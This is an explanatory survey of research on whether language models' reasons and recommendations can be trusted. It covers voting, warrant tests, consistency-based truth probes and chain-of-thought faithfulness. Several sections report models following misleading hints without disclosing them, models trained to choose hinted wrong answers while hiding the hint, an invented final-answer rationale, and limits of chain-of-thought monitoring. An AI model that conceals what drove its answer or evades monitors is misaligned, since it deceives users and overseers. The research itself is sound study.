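The simplest way to ask a related question is to repeat the original. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so their answers can vary between attempts, and taking the majority answer often improves accuracy. Mehta (2026), in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, describes an early result by Wang and colleagues in which voting among 40 attempts raised accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems from 56.5% to 74.4%.

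Voting works when the right answer is the model's most common one. If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time and its attempts are independent, a majority of five attempts will be right 68% of the time. If it is correct only 40% of the time, the majority will be right 32% of the time. More attempts move both results further from 50%. When the researchers asked Gemini whether the salt flat was south of the river, it answered no in 63% of its attempts, so a vote among a large number of attempts would almost always have given the wrong answer. The researchers exposed the error by reversing the question.

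Mehta tested voting with newer models on 100 grade-school problems. Going from one attempt to five raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 78% to 90% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 81% to 86%, but Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 78% to 74.3%. So agreement among attempts is often associated with accuracy on problems like these, but not for every model.

The study also tested whether voting made the reasoning more faithful. It counted a chain of thought as faithful if the model gave a different answer when told to answer without reasoning. By this measure GPT-5.2 hardly changed, from 0.54 to 0.51, while Claude rose from 0.27 to 0.89. This is a poor measure of faithfulness, because a model that can do easy sums without writing anything down may still describe correctly how it did them. Claude's rise is also odd, because the study applied the measure to each attempt separately, and making more attempts doesn't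 change how the model writes any one of them. The average should have stayed about the same, so something probably went wrong in the measurement, and the result isn't good evidence that agreement makes reasons more faithful.

### How far does a recommendation hold?

Much of the advice people want from AI systems has no agreed right answer, so Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, propose measuring how widely a recommendation holds. They start with a question that compares two options, such as whether a laptop or a tablet is better for college students, and change it in four ways.

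| What the tester does | Example | Category if the recommendation changes |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats the question | The same words ten more times | No Warrant |
| Presents the same choice differently | Reverses the options, or asks which is worse | No Warrant |
| Narrows the question | Engineering students | Conditional Warrant |
| Widens or shifts the question | High-school students | Basic Warrant |

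The first row in which the recommendation changes determines its category, and a recommendation that never changes gets Strong Warrant. A change in the narrower case isn't necessarily a mistake, since a laptop could be better for engineering students and a tablet for most others. The user can learn from the change what to find out before following the advice. The county, for example, would want to know that a system's advice to postpone inspections changes for bridges with a history of cracks.

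Vardi and Sedoc applied this to 100 everyday and professional choices. GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the seven models they tested, got No Warrant on 25 of them and Strong Warrant on 36. The much weaker GPT-4.1 nano got No Warrant on 78 and Strong Warrant on 9. Newer models do better, but repeating the question or making a harmless change in its presentation could still reverse a quarter of GPT-5.6 Sol's recommendations. Some of those choices may have been close to a tie, in which case changing the recommendation is reasonable.

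Letting a model reason before it answers doesn't reliably stop the way a question is presented from affecting the answer. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) measured how much the order of the options influenced the choices of four small open models. When the models wrote a chain of thought first, the estimated effect of order grew in all four and changed direction in one. The paper suggests that the written reasoning may rationalize the bias.

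Vardi and Sedoc had no ground truth, so they asked people to make the same 100 choices. People generally agreed more on choices where the model's recommendation had stronger warrant. The correlation was 0.41 for GPT-5.6 Sol and ranged from 0.15 to 0.59 across the seven models. Instability under rewording was associated with human disagreement for all seven, while instability under repetition was clearly associated with it for only four. This supports rewording a question over just repeating it. But people can agree on something false, and a model that learned from their writing may well agree with them.

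A smaller test came closer to measuring accuracy. Experts had sorted 40 choices into the four categories in advance and given a preferred option for 30 of them. On those 30, the models recommended the experts' preferred option every time the warrant was above the lowest category. This is encouraging, but the experts had picked or approved the examples to illustrate the categories, and real decisions may be less clear.

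The models' stated confidence was a worse guide in some cases. Vardi and Sedoc asked whether it is better for a musician to sell 100 tickets in a 100-seat venue or 750 in a 1,000-seat venue. GPT-5.4 mini reported 100% confidence in its answer, but its answer changed when the researchers repeated or rephrased the question.

Strong Warrant means only that none of the changes Vardi and Sedoc tried reversed the recommendation. If a budget shortfall leads a system to recommend postponing inspections, and every version of the question mentions the shortfall, the recommendation could pass every test. They acknowledge that testing too few variations can only make warrant look stronger than it is, and suggest letting decision-makers add their own variations.

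### Searching for arguments on both sides

The same idea could be used to test a way of judging arguments, rather than a single model. Future AI systems might be able to talk people into anything, so one proposal is to trust a format for arguments only if nobody can find high-scoring arguments in that format for opposite conclusions.

Under this proposal, an AI system must break its argument into small pieces that a person could judge without seeing the rest. Some pieces are assumptions, and others are single steps from assumptions to a conclusion. Software predicts whether careful human reviewers would accept each piece, and a scoring rule combines the predictions into a score for the whole argument. The rule can also reject vague terms or allow only a few fixed patterns of argument. Other AI systems then try to get high scores for both a claim and its negation. If they succeed, the scoring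 rule isn't safe to rely on, and people can tighten it and try again.

For example, suppose the rule allows arguments of the form "this bridge is of a certain kind, all bridges of that kind can wait for inspection, so this bridge can wait". Reviewers might accept that all bridges with falling loads can wait and, on another day, that no bridge with steel of this age can wait. A bridge of that age with falling loads then has high-scoring arguments both for and against waiting, which shows that reviewers are accepting general claims too easily.

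This depends on several things that nobody has shown to be possible. Important arguments would have to divide into pieces that people can judge, and some may not. The software would have to predict reviewers' judgments accurately, including on arguments too risky to show to real people. Most importantly, the AI systems would have to try equally hard on both sides. A system that held back its best argument for one side would make the scoring rule look safer than it was, and the proposal leaves open how to prevent this.

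Even if all of that worked, the test would miss an error that always favours the same side. A scoring rule that gave high scores to false claims and low scores to their true opposites would never produce a contradiction. The proposal treats the absence of contradictions as necessary but not sufficient. It would also keep scoring rules short and general, and stop them from using an argument's topic or conclusion, to make it harder to build in a bias towards particular conclusions. People could also test a rule on claims that they can check easily, such as what a piece of computer code will do.

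These measures would make it harder for an AI system to introduce a bias into the scoring rule unnoticed, but they don't remove a bias the reviewers already have. If every reviewer wrongly believed that steel of this age never cracks under light loads, a good argument for inspecting the bridge now would score badly, and a search for high-scoring arguments on both sides would find only the argument for waiting.

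## Can consistency alone pick out the true answers?

Suppose a county asks an AI system ten yes-or-no questions about a bridge, such as whether the bearings are corroded and whether the bypass has opened, and the answers are logically independent of each other. All 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible sets of answers are consistent, but only one set is entirely true.

The engineer could make the check stricter by also asking about the negation of each claim. The system then gives 20 answers, with just over a million possible combinations. Requiring opposite answers to a claim and its negation rules out 99.9% of these, but the 1,024 that remain include every possible set of answers to the original claims about the bridge.

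This quantifies the many-systems objection, that many incompatible sets of beliefs are each coherent. The isolation objection also applies, because if a crack opened in the bridge tonight, the system's ten answers would be as consistent tomorrow as they are today.

### Searching for truth inside a model

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, hoped these objections would matter less inside a language model. They argued that truth satisfies rules of consistency that few other features in a model are likely to satisfy, so searching for consistency might find the truth. Their method, contrast-consistent search, uses a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a text.

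The method gives the model each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". It then trains a probe, a small formula that turns the model's activations into a number between 0 and 1, meant to be the probability that the text is true. Before training, it subtracts the average "Yes" activations from the activations for each "Yes" version, and does the same for "No", so that the probe doesn't simply detect the last word.

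Call the two probabilities *p*⁺ for "Yes" and *p*⁻ for "No". Training adjusts the probe to make the sum of two penalties, averaged over all the questions, as small as possible:

consistency loss = (*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻))²

confidence loss = (min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻))²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always answering 0.5, so the confidence loss pushes the smaller probability towards 0. Neither loss uses the correct answers, so probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 have a consistency loss of 0.01 and a confidence loss of 0.04 whichever answer is correct.

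The method often finds something related to truth. Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, its probes were right 71.2% of the time. Asking the models directly, with an adjustment to balance their yes and no answers, gave 67.2%, and probes trained on the correct answers reached 83.7%. When the researchers tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered questions before the real one, one model's direct accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while its probe stayed above 82%.

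However, the losses don't determine which answers are the true ones. Swapping *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ for every question reverses all the answers and leaves both losses unchanged. Burns and colleagues scored the probe both ways and reported the higher accuracy, which requires knowing the correct answers. They suggest that claims joined by "and" could settle the matter in principle. (If A is false, "A and B" must be false, but if A is true, "A and B" may still be false.)

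### Any yes-or-no feature will do

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that features unrelated to truth can satisfy both losses perfectly. Let *h* be any feature that is either 1 or 0 for each question. It could be 1 when the question has an even number of letters and 0 when it has an odd number. Now take a probe with *p*⁺ = *h* and *p*⁻ = 1 − *h*. Its losses are

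consistency loss = (*h* − (1 − (1 − *h*)))² = (*h* − *h*)² = 0

confidence loss = (min(*h*, 1 − *h*))² = 0

The second line holds because either *h* or 1 − *h* is always 0. Squares can't be negative, so no probe can do better. The method's answer is the average of *p*⁺ and 1 − *p*⁻, which is *h*. This probe would correctly answer yes to "Are cats mammals?", but only because the question has 14 letters. For ten questions, there are 1,024 ways to choose *h*, one for each set of answers about the bridge.

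The proof shows that such probes exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. A simple formula may be unable to recover the number of letters from a model's activations, and truth may be easier to recover. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested which features the method finds in practice.

One experiment tested the probes on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, using film reviews. Each prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies and said, at random, that she thought the review was positive or negative. The probes were good at telling whether a review was positive when the prompts left Alice out, but when she was included, they predicted her opinion accurately and did badly on the review itself. They may not have represented Alice's beliefs, since they could have succeeded by detecting whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matched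 the one in the answer. Either way, the probes had found a consistent feature that wasn't the truth about the review.

Farquhar and colleagues also tried a standard statistical technique that ignores consistency and finds the direction in which the activations vary most. Its answers were similar to those of contrast-consistent search, which suggests that the consistency loss contributes little. Contrast-consistent search seems to work only when truth is the most prominent difference between the two versions of a question.

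Farquhar and colleagues doubt that more consistency rules would help. Representing what different political groups or believers in a superstition think helps a model predict text from the internet. Those beliefs can also be consistent, so a search with stricter rules could still find them instead of the model's own knowledge.

### What mutual prediction adds

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, add a second requirement. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), looks for labels that don't contradict one another and that also predict one another. For a set of claims *x*ᵢ with labels *y*ᵢ, it tries to maximize

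*U* = α × Σ log P(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ, all the other labelled claims) − number of contradictions

Here P is the probability the language model gives to a label after reading the other claims with their labels, and α sets how much prediction counts relative to contradictions. The method starts with a few random labels, typically eight. It then repeatedly picks a claim, gives it the label the model finds most probable, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises, and occasionally keeps one that lowers the score to avoid getting stuck. The researchers then train the model on the finished labels or show it the labels as examples.

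An example from the paper shows how prediction narrows the choices that consistency leaves open. In one pair of claims, the first rates lying as more harmless than honesty and the second rates honesty as more harmless than lying. Another pair makes the same comparisons between cheating on a program's tests and writing correct code. The two claims in each pair must get opposite labels, so four sets of labels are consistent. One set favours honesty and cheating, and another favours lying and correct code. These mixtures are hard to predict because, in human writing, people who object to lying usually object to cheating as well. The other two sets favour either honesty and correct code or lying and cheating, and the model gives the higher probability to the one that fits the ordinary meaning of "harmless".

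Logic alone couldn't have determined that choice. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, argue that the model already has the missing supervision, acquired from its training text. In their theory, a set of answers is coherent if the model assigns the whole set a high probability. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.3 to someone having mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, and 0.175 to each of four combinations without mayonnaise. For burgers alone, mustard is more likely than mayonnaise, at 0.35 against 0.3, but mayonnaise on both is the most probable pair.

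The most probable set of answers is a good guess only if the model's expectations match the world. Qiu and colleagues prove a version of this. Their lower bound on accuracy is best when the model's probabilities are as close as possible to those of the process that generates the correct answers. They warn that this is a worst-case guarantee and doesn't show that the method beats its alternatives in practice.

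They also report an encouraging preliminary test in which GPT-5 wrote honest solutions to hard mathematics problems and deliberately wrong but convincing ones. A model with only 0.6 billion parameters then evaluated them. It gave the deceptive solutions higher probability when it evaluated each solution alone, but the honest ones scored higher when the researchers measured how much solutions to related problems helped to predict one another.

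### How well does it work?

Wen and colleagues compared their method with contrast-consistent search and with training on labels from outside the model.

| Task | Contrast-consistent search | ICM | Training on outside labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this maths solution correct? | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| Is this answer true or a misconception? | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
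| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% (one person's label for each pair) |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | not reported | 79.7% | 80.5% (correct labels) |

In the blog task, people were right only about 60% of the time, so the model did much better with this method than people could have taught it to do. In the helpfulness task, the "correct" answer was the majority view of four people, which is a weaker standard than truth.

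The researchers also used the method to help train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, this assistant scored as well as one trained with Anthropic's human labels. It did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code. But another AI model did the scoring, so this comparison has no ground truth either.

The method fails when the model's training gives it no reason to connect the labels with the intended idea. Wen and colleagues counted a poem as better if it mentioned the sun, but told the model only to choose the better poem. The method did no better than guessing. Searching for predictable labels also fails without the ban on contradictions. On the helpfulness task, the search nearly always gave every claim the same label, which made the labels perfectly predictable but useless. Anthropic adds that the method can't handle long inputs, because the model has to read many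 labelled examples at once.

Later work makes the results in the table less impressive. *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, January 2026) found that showing a model a couple of examples with random labels closed 53% to 93% of the performance gap between no examples and many correctly labelled ones. Because random labels carry no information about truth, much of the improvement came from making the task clear to the model. A simple method that reused the model's own predictions as examples and removed contradictions closed 83% to 100% of the gap.

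They also found that the consistency rule for the misconceptions task used the correct answers. One question asks for the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host its national government, and the proposed answers include London, Rome and Moscow. The rule required the model to accept or reject all of these together, because all are wrong. If the model confidently rejected only Rome, the rule would lead it to reject the others too. As with BeliefBank's rules, part of the accuracy came from outside the model.

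When Shrivastava and colleagues ran the original code on the helpfulness task, the labels reached about 75% accuracy, then fell to about 46% before the run finished. Stopping the run at its best point would have required correct answers, which people who need the method don't have.

### When something else is easier to predict

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests contrast-consistent search and several other methods on harder data. It replaces ICM with a method that reuses a model's predictions and needs less compute, so its results are only indirect evidence about ICM.

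One dataset contains political statements, each labelled both for accuracy and for political leaning, with no correlation between the two. The researchers asked for accuracy. Every type of method except one gave labels that matched political leaning better than they matched the facts. (The exception combined many probes, but it didn't reliably help on other data.)

Another test mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no factual answer. A good method would give confident labels to the maths and uncertain ones to the opinions. The researchers' summary, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, reports that reusing the model's predictions instead led it to mark every politically liberal answer as correct. Those labels predict one another very well, because people who hold one liberal opinion tend to hold others. The many-systems objection therefore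 applies to mutual prediction too, since a model has learned several systems of belief from human writing, and the beliefs within each system predict one another.

These tests used Llama 3.1 models from 2024. A stronger model might represent truth more prominently, but it would probably also represent other people's beliefs better.

### Coherent explanations and successful actions

Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, argues that an explanation's coherence is a poor sign that it is true or that acting on it will succeed. He had Claude Opus 4.5 work on two engineering problems. In each round, the model read measurements, explained what was wrong, chose a change and saw the result. He counted an explanation as correct if the measurement it referred to changed as predicted.

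| Problem | Actions that improved the result | Correct explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Making small programs run faster | 72% | 41% |
| Choosing settings for training an image classifier | 60% | 90% |

If both columns cover the same attempts, at least 31% of the attempts to speed up programs worked despite a wrong explanation. In one case, the model proposed a change to reduce cache misses, which happen when a processor has to fetch data from slower memory. The program ran about 1% faster, but the rate of cache misses hardly changed, so the gain must have come from something else. In the training problem, the model correctly explained that a new setting had made training unstable, but after its fix, the error it was trying to reduce rose from 0.77 to 1.17.

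Chacón Sartori suggests that the difference depends on what the model can observe. The model can learn little from the measurements about what happens inside a processor, so it relies on rules of thumb that often work for reasons it gets wrong. Training an image classifier produces much more direct measurements, which make problems easier to identify but not necessarily easier to fix.

The best reply is that he never measured coherence. He treated every explanation as coherent because the model had to write in a structured format, but a format can't guarantee that reasons support one another. Without more and less coherent explanations to compare, he can't tell whether coherence makes success more likely. He answers that a single counterexample refutes the assumption that coherent explanations are always trustworthy. It does, but using coherence as evidence requires only the weaker claim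 that it raises the probability of truth, as agreement between independent witnesses can.

The figures are also fragile, since an appendix reports average success rates of at most about 33% for actions in another set of runs on the programs. Diagnosing a problem is a different skill from fixing it, so a failure to fix the problem doesn't count against the explanations.

The example of the faster program still matters because someone who believed the explanation would try the same change wherever cache misses were a problem, and it might not help. Similarly, the county could safely postpone one inspection on the system's advice, then use the system's false reason to postpone inspecting a bridge that needs it.

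### What outside evidence has to supply

In 1993 the philosopher Susan Haack proposed foundherentism, a theory that combines coherence with experience. She compared beliefs to entries in a crossword. A good entry fits both its clue, which represents experience, and the entries that cross it, which represent a person's other beliefs. The clues don't have to be infallible, but without any clues, many different sets of words could fill the grid and cross properly.

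In the bridge example, the number of claims the engineer has to check depends on how closely the ten claims are linked. If they are unrelated, each one she verifies halves the number of remaining sets of answers, so she has to check all ten. If they are so closely linked that only two opposite sets are consistent, checking one claim tells her which set is true. Coherence can therefore reduce the amount of outside evidence she needs, but it can't replace that evidence entirely.

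As with the witnesses, the evidence also has to come from a source that doesn't share the model's errors, such as a strain gauge rather than another answer from the same model.

Evidence about easy questions may not carry over to hard ones. Canavan and colleagues trained a probe on correctly labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to separate safe computer commands from malicious ones. They scored each method by how often it ranked a safe example above a malicious one. With the larger Llama model, the probe scored 87%, while no other method exceeded 75% when nearly all the training examples were safe. With the smaller model it scored only 67%, and on political statements it followed political leaning, as most of the other methods did.

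Chacón Sartori thinks even Haack's theory leaves something out. He argues that an AI system should also act on the basis of its explanation, so that it acts well because it has understood the problem. Even if an engineer confirmed with strain gauges that every reason the system gave for postponing the inspection was true, the system might still have recommended postponing it because of the budget shortfall.

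## Do models mention what changed their answer?

To find out whether the budget shortfall influenced the advice, the engineer could ask twice, mentioning the shortfall only once. If the system recommends postponing the inspection only when the request mentions the shortfall, the shortfall changed the advice, and the engineer can check whether the stated reasons include it. Researchers do this on a large scale with exam questions, adding a hint and counting how often models mention it.

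### How the hint experiment works

The researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question and records the answer. They then ask it again with a cue, which is added text that points to a different option, such as a remark that a professor favours it. They keep only the cases in which the answer changes to that option, since there is no influence to report when the model ignores the cue. They then count how many of these chains of thought mention the cue.

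Suppose a model answers 500 four-option questions. The cue changes its answer on 100 of them, and the chain of thought mentions the cue in 40 of those 100, so the mention rate is 40%.

Some of the 100 answers might have changed without the cue. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that models change their answers about 1% to 5% of the time without a cue, while cues make reasoning models switch about 10% to 30% of the time. If the model in the example changes 3% of its answers without a cue, that is 15 answers, and about five of them would match the cued option by chance. The cue didn't influence those five, so the corrected rate is 40 out of 95, or 42%.

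A model's mention rate can be low even when silent influence is rare. In the example, the cue changed the model's answer without being mentioned on about 55 of the 500 questions, or 11%. If a model changed its answer on only ten questions and mentioned the cue on two of them, its mention rate would be 20%, but silent influence would affect less than 2% of the questions.

The design goes back to Turpin and colleagues in 2023. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they added biasing features to prompts, such as a pattern in where the right answers appeared in the example questions, or an answer attributed to an authority. These features systematically influenced the models' answers on difficult reasoning tasks, but the models' explanations didn't mention them.

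### What Anthropic found in 2025

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran the experiment on two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. Averaged over all hint types, Claude mentioned the hint 25% of the time and R1 39%. Some hints were fairly neutral, such as a Stanford professor's opinion or fake metadata containing the answer. Others suggested wrongdoing, for example by telling the model that it had gained unauthorized access to a system and then giving it the answer. Claude mentioned the hints that suggested wrongdoing 41% of the time and R1 only 19%.

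The chains of thought that omitted a hint were, on average, substantially longer than those that mentioned it, which suggests that the models didn't leave hints out to keep their explanations short. The models also mentioned hints less often on harder questions.

The researchers suspected that a model would mention what changed its answer more often if it relied more on its written reasoning, so they trained Claude on difficult maths and coding problems. The mention rate at first rose by a relative 63% on one set of questions and 41% on another. It then levelled off, and much more training didn't raise it above 28% on the first set or 20% on the second.

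In a further experiment, Anthropic researchers rewarded models for choosing the wrong answers that hints pointed to. The models learned to do this more than 99% of the time, but in most test settings they mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time. In one example, a model had to choose which of four things increases cancer risk. A hint pointed to fish, and the model argued at length for fish without mentioning the hint.

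Anthropic acknowledges that the hints were somewhat contrived and that models could answer the questions without much reasoning. The study also covered only two models.

### Twelve open-weight models

Young's *Lie to Me* extended the experiment to 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The text hints changed the models' answers in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size only weakly predicted it.

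These figures are much higher than Anthropic's. DeepSeek R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study and 39% in Anthropic's. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the provider may have updated the model, and that his judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement.

He examined the effect of the judge separately. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 cases. The simplest searched for phrases such as "the professor suggested", and it counted 74.4% of the chains of thought as faithful. Adding a vote by three language models on the cases that the search missed raised this to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, which had to judge whether the chain of thought actually depended on the hint, gave 69.7%. (The paper's breakdown by hint implies about 82% for the phrase search alone, so the 74.4% may be wrong.)

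| Hint or model | Cases | Phrase search plus vote | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A professor favours this answer | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| You gave this answer before | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Metadata contains this answer | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Unauthorized access revealed this answer | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, all hints | 1,308 | 98.9% | 68.3% |
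| OLMo-3.1-32B, all hints | 997 | 71.9% | 81.0% |

The two methods disagreed most about the professor's opinion. In 883 cases, the search and vote counted a chain of thought as faithful and Sonnet didn't, while the reverse happened only twice. A model might, for instance, mention the professor's opinion and then argue separately for the same answer. This would alert a reader that the opinion could have mattered, but it would misrepresent what produced the answer if the separate argument made no difference.

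The choice of method also changes which models look best. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first by search and vote but seventh by Sonnet's judgements, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. Nobody labelled the cases by hand, so there is no ground truth to show which method is more accurate. Mention rates from studies that used different judges therefore can't safely be compared.

### What reaches the final answer

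Many users see only a model's final answer, not its chain of thought. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) took 10,506 cases where models had followed a misleading hint and searched the chain of thought and the final answer separately for words related to the hint.

| Where the words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | 55.4% |
| Both | 32.4% |
| Final answer only | 0.5% |
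| Neither | 11.8% |

Someone who read only the final answers would have missed the hint in about two thirds of the cases. The search was crude, though, because its keywords included ordinary words such as "pattern", "source" and "evaluation", which a long chain of thought may well contain for other reasons.

Some of the omissions are also less serious than they sound. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B used hint-related words in 93% of its chains of thought and in none of its 819 final answers. But its final answer was often a single letter, including in nearly all the cases with a hint about the grader. A single letter omits the hint because it gives no reasons at all, so it doesn't give the reader a false reason.

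Invented reasons are more troubling. In one case, DeepSeek R1 answered a question about diabetic patients. Its chain of thought included the fact that high blood sugar promotes bacterial growth, which supported option B. The hint pointed to option D, that mineral crusts are less likely to form on these patients' catheters. R1's final answer was D, with the explanation that diabetes makes people produce more urine, which dilutes the minerals that form the crusts. This argument did not appear in the chain of thought.

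The explanation is coherent but leaves out the hint that changed the answer, just as the reasons given about the bridge left out the budget shortfall that decided the advice. It would pass a check for contradictions, since omitting the deciding factor doesn't make the remaining statements conflict. Comparing the answers with and without the hint reveals its influence, but only a tester who already suspects the hint would know to remove it.

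### Cues that come from files and tools

A system that can search the county's files might learn of the budget shortfall from an email rather than from the engineer's request. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether the source matters, using 15 open-weight models, including large recent ones such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6.

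One of their scenarios concerned a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The model also received evidence of the user's preferences, for example that the user was liberal or conservative. This evidence was either a plain summary or raw material such as emails, and it appeared with the same wording in either the user's message or a tool's output. When an answer matched the user's preference, the researchers checked whether the chain of thought stated a decision to tailor the answer to that preference.

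All 15 models mentioned what changed their answer less often when the evidence came from a tool than when it came from the user's message. They also mentioned it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material. The gap between the user's message and the tool ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points across models. A second judge model gave higher rates for every model but reproduced the main findings. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably close the gap.

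Chance could also explain part of the gap. Each preference had only two sides, so some answers would match it by chance, leaving the model no influence to report. Gema and colleagues excluded cases in which the model took a firm position without any evidence of the user's preference, but this doesn't remove all the chance matches. If evidence from tools influences models less than what users tell them directly, chance matches would make up a larger share of the tool cases and lower the rate at which models report an influence. Even so, an engineer shouldn't assume that a system will report what it found in a file as readily as what she told it.

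### Is an omission unfaithful or just incomplete?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint experiment confuses incomplete explanations with false ones. Any readable explanation has to leave out much of what happens inside a model, so one that omits the hint may only be incomplete. They argue that if a model omits the hint only because it is being selective, some of its other explanations for the same answer should mention the hint.

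The test used three small models. When the cue was a professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 explanations mentioned it was close to 90% for one model, but below 50% for the other two. When metadata or black squares marked the answer, generating more explanations hardly raised the chance of a mention. Selectivity may therefore explain some omissions, but apparently not those involving metadata or black squares.

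The 90% also overstates how often the engineer would see the cue mentioned. A model that mentions a cue in only 13% of its explanations has an 89% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 independent attempts, and the engineer will usually read just one. Zaman and Srivastava are right that an omission doesn't make the stated reasons false, and they also found that a chain of thought can carry some of a hint's influence without naming it. But the county wants to know when the advice would change, and if money decided the advice, reasons that leave out money are a poor guide to that, whether we call them incomplete or unfaithful.

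### Cues that take work to use

A model can easily use a clue like "the answer is C" without mentioning it, because it only has to copy a letter. In August 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a study of clues that are harder to use, "CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite 'Unfaithfulness'". According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), when a model needed a chain of thought to use a clue, the chain of thought almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to detect that the model had used it.

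Dhoot and Hao (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, found something similar in 11 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. They were replicating a study by Emmons and colleagues that covered only Google's Gemini models. The simple hints gave the answer directly. A complex hint might number the letters from A = 0 and give the answer as (X + D) mod 4, the remainder when X + D is divided by 4. X + D is 23 + 3 = 26, which leaves a remainder of 2, so the hint points to C.

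With simple hints, every model chose the hinted answer without mentioning the hint more often than it chose that answer when given no hint. The difference was only 3 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B but 38 for GPT-5.5, so this kind of omission hasn't disappeared in more capable models. With complex hints, the largest difference was 5 points, and models that used the hints wrote out the working. Dhoot and Hao point out that this doesn't show models are more disposed to disclose complex hints, because they may just be less likely to use them.

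Which hints count as complex also depends on the model. Most of the models needed a chain of thought to use hints that involved multiplying large numbers, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 didn't. As models improve, they will probably be able to use more kinds of hint without one. Even when a model didn't need a chain of thought to use a hint, it left the hint unmentioned in at most 30% of cases. This is encouraging, but a model that mentions a hint in a chain of thought it didn't need does so out of habit, and further training could change that.

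For simple questions, then, an engineer learns little when the stated reasons don't mention some factor. For hard questions, the reasons are more informative, but mainly about influences that themselves take several steps to work out. A hard question can still have a cue that is easy to use. For example, it is difficult to judge whether an ageing bridge can safely go without an inspection for two more years, but "money is short, so postpone it" takes no calculation. Anthropic's hints were easy to use however hard the question was, which may be why it found that models mentioned them less often on harder questions.

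### Asking for reasons can change the answer

The engineer could require the system to write its reasons before its recommendation, so that the reasons could influence it, but this may change the recommendation. In *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) had language models answer a survey as if they were residents, about affordable housing planned either two miles or an eighth of a mile from home. Three of the models answered matching questions in three ways, giving only a choice, a choice and then a brief explanation, or a brief explanation and then a choice. The table gives the share of choices made with an explanation that differed from the choice made without one.

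| Model | Choice, then explanation | Explanation, then choice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.6% | 20.6% |
| Phi-4 14B | 20.6% | 29.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.4% | 35.3% |

An explanation can't influence a choice that comes before it, so the middle column roughly shows how much the choices vary for other reasons, such as randomness in how models generate text. This variation could account for most of the change in Phi-4 but hardly any in Gemma.

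Some of the changes were systematic. Qwen's and Gemma's average support for the housing fell when they wrote their explanations before choosing. All three models also mentioned distance more often in explanations written before the choice, by 14 to 34 percentage points. Writing about distance may have given it more weight in the choice, although Cai and colleagues didn't test this. A survey of attitudes has no right answers, so the changed choices aren't necessarily worse. Larger models might also behave differently.

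Having to write its reasons first may change the system's recommendation, so the order matters in the county's audit. If the system normally gives recommendations without reasons, an engineer who tests it by asking for reasons first could approve advice that the county never receives.

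## Did the stated reasons produce the answer?

A system can write its reasons before its recommendation without the recommendation depending on them. Researchers test for this dependence by changing the question, editing the written reasoning or looking inside the model, but they disagree about what each method can show.

### One word in the question

*Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) tested a model's explanations by inserting words into its input. In one example, the model read that a man in a black suit was playing an instrument with his symphony. It had to say whether this implied, contradicted or left open the statement "A tall person in a suit." It answered "left open" and explained that not all men are tall. When the researchers inserted "blue" before "suit" in the statement, the model switched to "contradiction", which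 is right because the suit is black. But it explained the new answer with "A man is not a tall person" and didn't mention the colour.

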